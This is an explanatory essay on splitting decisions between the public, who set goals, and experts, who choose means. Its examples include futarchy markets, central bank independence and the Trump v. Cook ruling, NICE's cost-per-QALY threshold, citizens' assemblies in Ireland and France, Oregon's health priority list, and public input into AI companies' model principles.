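*Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* reports feedback from the council that the trial turned its members into traders and gave them no information about how projects would use the money. Council members normally judge a project's plans and whether it suits the network's wider purposes. The trial measured only deposits, so it can't show which method served those purposes better.

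The longest-running use is probably at MetaDAO, an online organisation whose members hold tokens that work rather like shares. Traders there bet on whether a proposal would raise the token's price. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen other teams had used the system. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that traders rejected a plan to sell $6 million of tokens to two investment firms at 30 to 40 percent below the market price. In 2026, traders approved a buyout of another project's token holders, after approving an earlier version that nobody carried out, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*.

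These decisions involve real money, but token holders mostly agree that they want a higher price, so the cases provide little evidence about how futarchy would work in a country whose citizens want different things. People also still control the system from outside. Blockworks reports that any three of six key holders can cancel a proposal. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may decide how a market works and which values it contains, even if members approve it in a routine vote.

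### When the division can work

Christiano's and Hanson's proposals both need a goal that the public can state clearly enough for someone else to pursue. Progress must be measurable soon enough to correct mistakes, and the public must have decided roughly how much of its other goals it would give up for this one. Token price meets these conditions for most investors, but "national welfare" meets them only after representatives have settled many of the disputes that politics is usually about.

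The means must not raise large questions of value either. The county could improve its road score by recording every journey or by banning everyone over seventy from driving, and traders would consider only the effect on deaths and hours. The council could forbid such measures or subtract points for them, and Christiano counts rights among the aims that citizens choose, but someone has to foresee the problem. If specialists find that the best means would deprive people of something they never agreed to give up, they have to return the choice to the public. That should happen less often to a central bank with an inflation target than to a government that has promised to make its country flourish.

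## Central banks and drug appraisal: the division of labour in practice

A central bank decides how expensive it is to borrow money. When it raises its interest rate, people and firms spend less, which slows the rise in prices but usually costs some people their jobs. Since the late 1980s many governments have handed this decision to officials whom voters can't remove. This arrangement looks a lot like Christiano's division between citizens who choose aims and specialists who choose means, although no government adopted it for his reasons.

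### Two kinds of independence

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of central bank independence. A bank has goal independence if it may set the final goals of its policy, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it may choose how to reach its goals, whoever set them. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow by a fixed percentage each year would have neither.

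The usual argument for instrument independence is that a government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates to produce a boom, because employment rises before inflation does. Workers and firms learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Officials who never stand for election have less reason to create such a boom.

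This argument doesn't extend to goals. Economists often describe what a central bank should do as keeping a loss as small as possible. A simple version is

> Loss = (gap between inflation and its target)² + μ × (gap between output and its target)²

where μ (mu) is the weight on output relative to inflation. Suppose oil prices jump, and the bank can respond harshly or gently. The harsh policy leaves inflation 1 point above its target and output 2 percent below. The gentle one leaves inflation 2 points above and output 1 percent below. If μ is 0.5, the harsh policy has a loss of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the gentle one has a loss of 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so the bank should be harsh. If μ is 2, the losses are 9 and 6, and it should be gentle. Economists can forecast the gaps, but μ is the same sort of number as the county's exchange rate between lives and hours of driving.

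The American economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that a government could resist the temptation to inflate by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In his model, the banker should still care about other things, because someone concerned only with inflation would do too little to soften recessions. Carl Walsh and others later showed that, in theory, a country could do better by appointing someone who shares the public's μ and cutting their pay when inflation rises. Both schemes assume that society already has a view about μ. Debelle and Fischer concluded that central banks need a clear mandate from outside and should answer to elected representatives for how they carry it out.

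Debelle and Fischer were also worried about Germany, whose central bank, the Bundesbank, was famous for its independence. If people believed its promises to reduce inflation, they should have adjusted their wages and prices quickly, and Germany should have lost little output in bringing inflation down. Debelle and Fischer compared the output that countries lost in recessions with the fall in inflation. In the early 1980s, the United States lost output worth 16.2 percent of GDP while inflation fell by 8.83 percentage points, a ratio of 1.83. Between 1981 and 1986, Germany lost 21.2 percent while inflation fell by 5.95 points, a ratio of 3.56. Two countries are weak evidence, and some American recessions had worse ratios than some German ones. But across a larger group of rich countries, those with more independent central banks also tended to lose more output in recessions. Debelle and Fischer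 thought a central bank that didn't have to explain itself to a legislature would probably become too hard on inflation.

### Who sets the target

All the central banks in this table choose their own interest rates. They differ in how much of the goal they also choose.

| | Who states the broad goal | Who picks the number | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Parliament | Finance minister, originally by agreement with the bank's governor | 1 to 3 percent, in 2002 |
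| United Kingdom | Parliament | Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) | 2 percent, in 2003 |
| Euro area | The EU's treaties | European Central Bank | 2 percent, in 2021 |
| United States | Congress | Federal Reserve | 2 percent, in 2012 |

Debelle and Fischer used New Zealand's central bank as their example of one with no goal independence. Its governor had a contract with the government and was accountable for meeting the inflation target. The United Kingdom adopted something similar in 1997. The European Central Bank has more freedom to choose its numerical target, but the treaties require it to put stable prices first. Voters have little chance of changing that, since every member state would have to agree.

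The Federal Reserve (Fed) probably has the most freedom over goals. Congress has told it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, without saying how much of one to give up for the other. The Fed therefore chose its own inflation target and largely chooses its own μ.

Even the British system leaves some of μ to officials. The Chancellor sets the inflation target, but after a shock the Bank of England still has to decide how quickly to bring inflation back to it, and a faster return usually means more unemployment. A minister could write a more detailed mandate, but it would be hard to cover every shock, and a minister who kept revising the mandate would soon be setting interest rates.

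### Whether independence lowers inflation

Around 1990, several groups of economists read central banks' founding laws and gave each bank points for provisions that protected it from the government. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared such scores with economic results in sixteen rich countries. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their growth was no worse.

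Debelle and Fischer tested which provisions of central bank law mattered for inflation in 17 industrialised countries. Each extra point for instrument independence, such as for the right not to finance the government, was associated with average inflation about 1 percentage point lower. The standard error was 0.55, so the real figure could be close to zero or about twice as large. A legal duty to pursue stable prices was associated with inflation 4.3 points lower when considered alone. Once they allowed for instrument independence, the difference fell to 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance. Rules about appointing the governor and board made no clear difference. The results fit their view that a bank should choose its means but not its goals, though a sample of 17 countries is weak evidence by itself.

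The pattern in the early studies also disappeared when researchers added poorer countries, possibly because governments there paid less attention to the law. But countries that replaced their central bank governors more often, which is harder to disguise, tended to have higher inflation.

Later research mostly supports the link. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) analysed 59 studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but a real effect remained after they corrected for this. Luis Jácome and Samuel Pienknagura (2022) followed 17 Latin American countries over about a century and found that inflation fell steadily after a country made its central bank more independent.

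Showing that independence *causes* low inflation is much harder. Germans might dislike inflation so much that they would have kept it low under any system, and also chosen an independent bank to help. Peter Hall argued in 1994 that Germany's system of wage bargaining deserved at least as much credit as the Bundesbank. Debelle returned to the question in a 2017 speech in London, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, when he was deputy governor of Australia's central bank. He reported that Ed Balls and co-authors had added twenty years of data and still found lower inflation where banks had instrument independence. But over those years many banks had also adopted inflation targets, and cheap Chinese goods had held prices down. He admitted that for rich countries the case relied mostly on "assertion, rather than empirical proof", and he called China, which had low inflation without an independent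 bank, a very large counterexample.

Thomas Drechsel (2024) avoided part of this problem by studying changes within one country. He used archives to count US presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Many contacts involved no pressure, so he relied on the well-documented case of Richard Nixon, who pressed the Fed's chairman for lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the following decade without raising output. A national dislike of inflation can't easily explain this, since the country is the same throughout, but the estimate depends heavily on how typical Nixon was.

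The evidence on central bank independence since Debelle's speech is mixed. Inflation rose above 9 percent in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area in 2022, so independence doesn't guarantee low inflation. In Turkey, where President Erdoğan had dismissed three governors in under two years and insisted on low interest rates, official inflation passed 80 percent.

The evidence makes it likely that instrument independence lowers inflation, especially where politicians would otherwise interfere a lot. If it does so without reducing growth or jobs, as Alesina and Summers's results suggest, a country can adopt it without settling how much inflation matters. As with the county's swap of speed limits, though, the choice is that easy only if nobody has left out anything important.

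### Who gains and who loses

Interest rates affect some people much more than others. A rise helps savers and hurts people repaying loans. It also changes the exchange rate, which affects exporters differently from, say, hairdressers. Debelle pointed out that this has always been true and asked why it had become a threat to independence.

One of Debelle's answers was that wages had stagnated for many people, which made them notice who was doing better. Another was that central banks had changed their methods. After the financial crisis of 2008, with interest rates already near zero, several central banks created money to buy huge quantities of government bonds. The purchases were meant to encourage spending partly by raising the price of assets such as shares and houses, which benefits people who own them. They also overlap with the government's decisions about managing its debt. Debelle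 accepted that if a central bank's tools now have larger effects on who gets what, the legitimacy of instrument independence could suffer.

Debelle also noted that unemployment affects the distribution of income far more than interest rates do. A bank that refused to buy bonds and let a recession drag on wouldn't have been neutral either. These are good reasons to think the purchases were justified, but they don't show that the bank was the right body to decide, because a government could have supported spending through taxes and benefits and chosen whom to help. Debelle complained that governments had mostly left the job to central banks, which then felt obliged to try anything that might work.

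He had a similar worry about financial stability, which many central banks must now protect. Everyone agrees that 2008 was unstable, but officials still have little guidance on how much growth to give up for a lower risk of another crisis. They end up choosing part of the goal themselves, as officials do under the vague laws that Sunstein described.

Debelle's main reply to the complaint about unelected officials was that such officials carry out policy in many other areas, and that central bankers now explain themselves much more than they used to. They publish forecasts, give speeches and answer legislators' questions. These explanations work well when a bank has missed a target that someone else set, but less well when people object to a side effect the target didn't cover, because the bank can truthfully say it did its job.

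### Who can fire the officials

Officials who could lose their jobs over an unpopular decision have little freedom to choose the means. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled on this in two cases, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion in both.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, at will. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 because keeping her didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld that limit in 1935, but the majority overruled the precedent. Part of Chief Justice Roberts's argument was that officials who use executive power must answer to the president so that the president can answer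 to the people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of similar commissions have probably lost their protection too.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to preserve Fed governors' protection from being fired without cause. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, in August 2025, citing allegations that she had made false statements in mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies committing fraud. The majority said that a president may remove a governor only for a substantial cause, and only after showing her the evidence and letting her respond. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know that when they voted on interest rates. The justices let Cook stay while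 the case continues. They didn't decide whether Trump had a good enough cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) stresses.

The two rulings fit together awkwardly. If executive power is legitimate only when officials answer to an elected president, it isn't obvious why the people who set interest rates should be an exception. Roberts justified the exception by arguing that the Fed continued a tradition from 1791, when the country's founders set up a national bank and kept it out of the president's control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, and the dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why only monetary policy should be exempt.

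History may settle what American law allows, but it doesn't explain why interest rates are special. The argument from temptation explains this better, because the reward for cutting rates before an election is large and the damage comes later. But a president might also be tempted to have competition officials go easy on a friend's company. The Fed is also an odd central bank to make the exception for, since it chooses so much of its own goal. Roberts's point about accountability would be easier to answer if Congress set the Fed's goal in more detail.

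Trump has continued to pursue the allegations against Fed governor Lisa Cook, setting up a "committee of inquiry" on 9 October, according to Rugaber's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The Fed had raised interest rates in September, although Trump wanted a cut and had appointed its new chairman, Kevin Warsh. The committee's members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and an official he picked to lead another agency, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook's lawyer said on 17 November that she would not attend the hearing, and called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The administration has threatened to go ahead without her. It has set the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend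 ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

A central bank can be independent even if its officials can be fired for serious misconduct. But the president who would judge this case also wants lower interest rates, and removing Cook would let him choose her replacement. Even if the allegations were true and serious, people would struggle to tell whether he had fired her because of them.

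### The price of a year of healthy life

In England, a public body called the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new medicines are good enough value for the National Health Service (NHS) to buy. Until recently, it also set the standard for good value.

NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in worse health counts for less, and researchers work out how much less by asking members of the public to compare states of health. If people think ten years with a certain disability are as good as seven years without it, each year with the disability counts as 0.7 QALYs.

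Suppose patients on the present treatment live for three years at a quality of 0.5, which is 1.5 QALYs. A new drug would give them four years at 0.7, or 2.8 QALYs, and would cost £41,600 more per patient. NICE divides the extra cost by the extra benefit:

> £41,600 / (2.8 − 1.5) = £32,000 per QALY

For about two decades, NICE normally treated anything under £20,000 per QALY as good value and wanted additional reasons for paying between £20,000 and £30,000. It needed a stronger case above £30,000, so this drug would probably have failed. In 2026, NICE raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 on the direction of ministers, so the drug now has a chance. The British government agreed to the increase in December 2025 as part of a deal in which the United States exempted British medicines from tariffs.

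To make the change, ministers first had to give themselves the power to tell NICE what threshold to use. They argued in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments, which is "a matter of public policy" and therefore for the elected government to decide. NICE would still assess the evidence on each drug and choose its other methods. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, ministers were reducing NICE's goal independence but not its instrument independence.

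Most of the people who answered the government's consultation were unhappy. There were 203 responses, from 80 professionals, 76 organisations and 47 private individuals.

| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the ministers' power to the standard threshold | 24% | 57% |
| Apply the power to all NICE guidance on health spending | 34% | 53% |
| Don't require NICE to consult on changes that follow from a direction | 14% | 76% |

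The figures show strong opposition, but the 57 percent who disagreed wanted quite different things. Many didn't want ministers to have any such power, and 40 percent of the written answers to that question mentioned political interference. But 62 percent of businesses also disagreed, and those in favour of a wider power thought it would make Britain more attractive to the industry. On the second proposal, 89 percent of businesses agreed, while 36 of the 47 individuals disagreed.

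The government went ahead anyway. It said NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on a change of threshold, because that would undermine the principle that the decision belongs to elected ministers. This doesn't follow, because ministers routinely consult on decisions that remain theirs, as they had just done on this one.

The line between policy and method is also less clear than the government suggested. Some respondents wanted ministers to control NICE's discount rate too. The government refused, saying that NICE should set its other methods independently and from evidence. But a discount rate rests partly on a judgement about how much the future matters, so by the government's own reasoning ministers ought to have a say in it.

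### Trading health for health

Many health economists think the threshold is something to measure. If the NHS has a fixed budget, the money for a new drug has to come from other care, such as nurses, scans or operations, and patients who miss out on that care lose some health. The right threshold is then the amount the NHS would otherwise have spent to produce one QALY. If NICE approves a drug that costs more than that per QALY, other patients lose more health than those who take the drug gain.

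Karl Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated this figure at about £13,000, from how death rates varied with spending in different parts of England. If they are right, the £41,600 for the new drug would have produced 3.2 QALYs elsewhere, while the drug produces only 1.3. For a drug at the top of the new range, the NHS would lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one it gained. Huseyin Naci and colleagues applied a slightly higher figure, £15,000, to the drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They estimated that these drugs had produced 3.75 million QALYs and that the same money could have produced 5 million.

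These estimates are uncertain. Claxton and colleagues used data from around 2008 and had to make assumptions to convert deaths into QALYs. Areas that spend more may also differ in other ways. But people can improve an estimate, and a minister who simply picks £35,000 hasn't shown that it is wrong.

With a fixed budget, NICE uses the threshold to trade some people's health for other people's health. If a QALY is worth the same whoever gets it, the better choice depends only on the facts. The county, by contrast, was trading two different goods, lives and driving time, and no amount of road data could supply the exchange rate between them. The economists' conclusion does depend on the values that the NHS should produce as much health as possible and that everyone's QALYs count equally. But once someone accepts those values, the threshold is a fact to be estimated, and ministers have no reason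 to choose it.

People can reasonably reject one of those values. Many think that helping someone who is severely ill matters more, and NICE already multiplies the benefit of some drugs for severe conditions by up to 1.7. Paying more today may also encourage companies to develop drugs that will help future patients and become cheap when their patents run out. And a government may care about protecting jobs in the drug industry or avoiding American tariffs, which QALYs don't measure. Elected ministers are the right people to weigh these concerns against health.

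The government can't weigh tariffs, jobs and future drugs against patients' health without knowing how much health it is giving up. Giving the NHS extra money for the drugs doesn't remove the loss, because that money could have paid for other care. The government could accept the economists' estimate, or publish a better one, and then explain why the other considerations justify the loss. The patients who lose out are especially owed that explanation, because most will never know that a new drug is the reason they waited longer for an operation.

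## Citizens' assemblies, public consultation and what people want from experts

When British ministers consulted the public about NICE's threshold, most of the replies came from professionals and organisations. This often happens in public consultations, because anyone may answer but most who do have a job at stake or a strong opinion. A citizens' assembly tries to avoid this by inviting people who hadn't asked to take part and giving them time to learn about the subject.

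### How an assembly works

Most assemblies go roughly like this:

1. A government or parliament sets a question and a deadline.
2. Organisers contact thousands of people at random and ask whether they would be willing to take part.
3. From those who say yes, the organisers draw about 100 to 200 by lot, in such a way that the group matches the population in age, sex, region, education and so on.
4. The members meet over several weekends. They question scientists, officials, campaigners and people with direct experience, and talk in small groups with a facilitator.
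5. They write recommendations and vote on them.
6. The government or parliament decides what to do with the result. It often promises to reply and hardly ever promises to obey.

The deliberative polls that made people's preferences more nearly single-peaked are similar, but they only measure opinions and don't ask the group for recommendations.

### Ireland and abortion

From 1983 the Irish constitution gave a fetus a right to life equal to its mother's, which made nearly all abortions illegal. Politicians considered the subject politically risky, and in 2016 they passed it to an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. After five weekends, 87 percent of the members who voted said the provision should not stay as it was. In a later ballot, 64 percent said abortion should be available for any reason, though most of them wanted a time limit. A parliamentary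 committee then recommended repeal, and the government published a plan for abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose repeal.

The assembly wasn't far more liberal than the country, though many politicians had thought it was. It's less clear that it changed voters' minds. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly probably had more effect on politicians, who learned that a proposal they had feared could win.

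Assemblies don't always predict so well how the public will vote. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, one on the family (67.7 percent against) and one on care (73.9 percent against). The government had changed the assembly's wording, so we can't tell whether the original would have done better.

### France and the climate

The French climate convention grew out of the "yellow vest" protests, which forced the government to abandon an attempt to raise a carbon tax in 2018. President Emmanuel Macron then asked 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020.

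This reversed Christiano's division of labour, since the government set the target and the citizens looked for the means. It made sense because people were angry about the means. Economists could tell the government that a carbon tax would reduce emissions, but not whether it was fair to people who had to drive to work.

The convention made 149 proposals, including compulsory energy renovation of homes, a ban on advertising heavily polluting goods and a new crime of "ecocide". Macron had promised that its proposals would go "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. According to Natura Sciences, he rejected three and promised to send on the other 146 unfiltered. He couldn't really promise this, because neither he nor the convention could oblige parliament to pass anything. Courant (2021) called the episode a cautionary tale for that reason in *The promises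 and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*. The Senate blocked a referendum on adding the environment to the first article of the constitution.

Estimates of how much of the convention's work became policy depend on who made them and when. *What went wrong with the French climate convention* gives figures based on the climate bill of 2021 and the government's own measures. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) looked at the longer term in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

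| | Adopted unchanged | Adopted in modified form | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The later count is much more favourable, but the "modified" category is broad. For example, the government turned the crime of ecocide into a lesser offence, and the convention's members gave it 2.7 out of 10 for that. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, and that detailed proposals did better than vague ones. Some of the proposals hadn't been part of the political debate before the convention. So the citizens influenced what the government considered, but the government kept most of the control over what to adopt.

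### France and the end of life

The government asked its next convention to answer a question rather than draft laws. Between December 2022 and April 2023, 184 citizens spent 27 days considering whether the rules on care for dying people suited every situation. French law already allowed doctors to sedate some patients until they died, but it didn't allow doctors to help patients die.

The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a consultative body that hosted both conventions, published the votes. Ninety-seven percent thought care for the dying needed improvement, and 76 percent wanted to allow active help to die. The 23 percent who opposed this worried about pressure on vulnerable people and said France had never fully applied its existing law. The report set out the arguments on both sides, and 92 percent voted to adopt it, according to CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026). Most of the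 opponents must have voted for a report whose main conclusion they rejected.

Members who wanted a change disagreed about its form. In assisted suicide the patient takes a lethal drug, and in euthanasia someone else administers it. A free choice between the two got 40 percent, assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception got 28 percent, assisted suicide alone got 10 percent, and euthanasia alone got 3 percent.

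Parliament chose the 28 percent option, assisted suicide with exceptions. AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026) summarises the new law, which requires patients to take the drug themselves unless they are physically unable to. If we order the options from no help at all to free choice, and assume that the assembly members who chose none of the four forms wanted no help at all, the median member favours assisted suicide with exceptions. By Black's reasoning, that option could then have beaten free choice in a straight vote, even though free choice had the largest group of supporters.

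The law took more than three years. The two chambers couldn't agree, so the National Assembly used its constitutional power to decide alone (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir*, 2026). It passed the text on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241 (Robillard, *La loi sur l'aide à mourir est promulguée*). Patients must be adults who are French or settled in France, and have a serious, incurable and life-threatening illness in an advanced or terminal phase. They must also have suffering that treatment can't relieve or, if they have refused or stopped treatment, that they find unbearable. Because they must be able to express a free and informed wish up to the last moment, nobody can make an advance request that would apply once they have lost the capacity to decide. The convention had been divided over whether to allow such requests and over access for minors.

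The law has been in force since August, but nobody can use it until the government issues decrees on the procedure. In November the health minister, Stéphanie Rist, said the decrees would come in January 2027 and the law would apply from then, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Aide à mourir* (2026). *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (Robillard, 2026) describes a draft decree under which, if a patient wants palliative care, the doctor must contact a specialist team, and if no such care is available, the procedure for help to die ends. This could affect many people, because the convention found that access to palliative care varied greatly across the country.

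### Self-selection, agendas and mandates

Organisers invite people at random, but those people decide whether to come. Before the United Kingdom's climate assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people offered to take part. If the public is evenly divided about a policy and its supporters are twice as likely to volunteer, two thirds of the volunteers will be supporters, and choosing a good mix of ages and regions may not correct this. Organisers can also select for opinions, and the British ones asked volunteers how worried they were about climate change, but organisers can only balance the opinions they think to ask about.

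This objection is much stronger against a close vote than a lopsided one. If France had been evenly divided on assisted dying, and discussion had changed nobody's mind, supporters would have had to be three times as likely as opponents to join the convention to produce a 76 percent majority. That seems unlikely, and French opinion polls had shown large majorities in favour for years.

Control of the agenda worries me more than self-selection would worry most organisers.

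Whoever writes a citizens' assembly's question decides much of what its members can discuss. The climate convention could discuss how to cut emissions by 40 percent, but not whether 40 percent was the right target. Organisers also choose most of the experts, and members who know little about the subject at first could easily depend on those experts.

Lawyers turned the climate convention's proposals into legal language, and the organising committee disagreed about whether the citizens could vote on the lawyers' texts. Under a compromise, members discussed the texts online and could reject a text if at least 15 of them voted against it. They rejected 5 out of 95. This gave the citizens some control over their experts, although only 68 of the 150 took part. The evidence that assemblies can resist outside pressure is weaker, since most have had so little power that lobbyists had little reason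 to try to influence them.

Finally, the public doesn't elect the members and can't vote them out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont pressed this point in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). After several weekends of evidence, the members no longer think like the rest of the public, so it isn't obvious why everyone else should defer to them. A citizen who disagrees with the assembly can't assume that she would have changed her mind if she had heard the same evidence.

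Lafont's argument seems right against assemblies that make binding decisions, perhaps including the one in Ingham's test of authority. It has less force when somebody accountable decides afterwards. Claire Thoury, CESE's president, says that conventions replace neither parliament nor political decisions. In Ireland every voter could vote on repeal. But an assembly that only advises is easy to ignore. Boswell, Dean and Smith (2022), in *Can citizen deliberation address the climate crisis*, argue that climate assemblies need closer links with ordinary politics to have any effect. The Ecologic Institute's *Lessons learned from Citizens Assemblies in Member States* (2021) concludes from Britain's experience that recommendations stand little chance without political backing.

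### Oregon's list

In 1990 the state of Oregon tried to set priorities with a formula. It wanted to give public health insurance to more poor people and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission had to rank the treatments, so that legislators could decide how far down the list the money would go. Its draft covered about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, ranked by cost per QALY, the measure that NICE uses, with the lowest cost first. The physician David Hadorn published some of the results in 1991, including these neighbours:

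| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality | Years | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a damaged tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 372 |

In an ectopic pregnancy the embryo grows outside the womb, and the woman can bleed to death. Surgery for this condition and capping a tooth both cost a little under $120 per QALY. The state could cap about 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and the formula counted those caps as roughly equal in value to the woman's life. The public and the commissioners found the list absurd, and the commission withdrew it.

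Hadorn thought the formula had left out people's strong sense of duty to rescue someone who will otherwise die. David Eddy, another physician, blamed poor data on costs and benefits. They may both have been right, but better data wouldn't have removed the problem Hadorn saw, because under any formula of this kind, treating enough teeth would outweigh saving a life.

The commission had drawn on the public's values by taking its quality weights from a telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians. But they had said how bad various symptoms were, not how many toothaches would be as bad as a death, and they realized they rejected the result only when they saw it. This fits Dewey's view that people revise their goals as they learn what pursuing them involves.

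The commissioners then sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories using their own judgement and what people had said at 47 public meetings. Most of those who came to the meetings worked in health care, and few were poor enough to be on the programme. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery went to the top. The commissioners also moved individual treatments by hand when their places looked wrong. The new list, finished in 1991, had 709 items, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan because it thought the survey's weights might discriminate against disabled people. Oregon dropped the weights, and the plan began in 1994.

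By then little of the formula remained. The new ranking was easier to defend in public, but it may have produced less health for the money. NICE makes the same kind of trade-off as Oregon did in its first list, but it judges one drug at a time, so people don't see dental treatment ranked above lifesaving treatment.

### What people want from experts

People who reject an expert's formula may still want experts involved. In 2017 the political scientist Eri Bertsou tested this with 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece. Each person chose between two hypothetical procedures for making policy on one issue. The procedures varied at random in who designed the policy, who made the decision and who carried it out. The table shows how much more often people chose a procedure when independent experts, rather than elected representatives, did each job.

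| Job given to experts | All five issues | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | 9 points | 18 points |
| Taking the decision | No significant difference | 7.5 points |
| Carrying out the policy | 9 points | 18 points |

Only Poles clearly wanted elected representatives to take the decision, by 8 points, although Bertsou had expected people in general to want this. Across all the countries, a referendum raised support by about 5 points compared with a vote in parliament.

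These results suggest that many people would accept something like Christiano's division of labour. But whoever designs a policy also decides which options reach the people who choose, so respondents may have been giving experts more control over goals than they realised. The climate result is also hard to interpret, because people may think climate policy is a technical matter, or they may expect experts to choose the policies they already favour. Bertsou deliberately omitted outcomes from the descriptions, though she accepts that some people may have imagined them.

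In an Italian experiment that specified the outcome, Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024), in *Beyond parliamentarism*, asked 5,008 people in August 2021 to imagine that Italy had introduced an inheritance tax, and to rate how it had made the decision. In the twelve versions, parliament, the voters or a government of experts decided, with or without consulting the others. People's ratings depended most on whether they liked this kind of tax. They rated referendums highest, and rated a government of experts deciding alone no higher than parliament. But when parliament consulted experts first, people who disliked the tax found the decision more acceptable. An advisory referendum before parliament decided made no such difference.

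The experts in this experiment always agreed with the decision, so it can't show what happens when a government ignores them. Janne Ingelbeen of Ghent University designed an experiment in Flanders to find out, described in the abstract of *Legitimacy at Risk*. The government follows, rejects or conceals expert advice on either a moral or a technical issue, and both citizens and experts judge the result. The abstract was written before there were findings to report.

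Support for experts may also depend on politics. Vittori, Rojon and colleagues (2025) found in *Are citizens' preferences for who should govern linked to their voting behaviour* that Italians who wanted experts in government were more inclined to vote for left-wing parties, perhaps because those parties had been more supportive of Italy's past governments of experts. All these surveys measure only whether people see a procedure as legitimate, so a procedure that does well in them could still be unjust.

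### Public input into AI principles

Some AI companies have asked the public to help choose the principles their systems follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. The resulting "public constitution" shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. It put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers trained a model on each text. The models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's text showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added a principle from the project about respecting disability rights. OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of collecting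 public input. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it to address some of their disagreements but not others.

In both cases the company set the questions and decided what to adopt, much as the French government did, but with no parliament or referendum afterwards. On Steingrüber and Baum's analysis, this matters less while users can easily switch to another system. Even after the public has chosen a principle, someone has to decide how to apply it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw. If the public asks for impartiality, the company training the model still has to decide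 what an impartial answer about abortion would look like.
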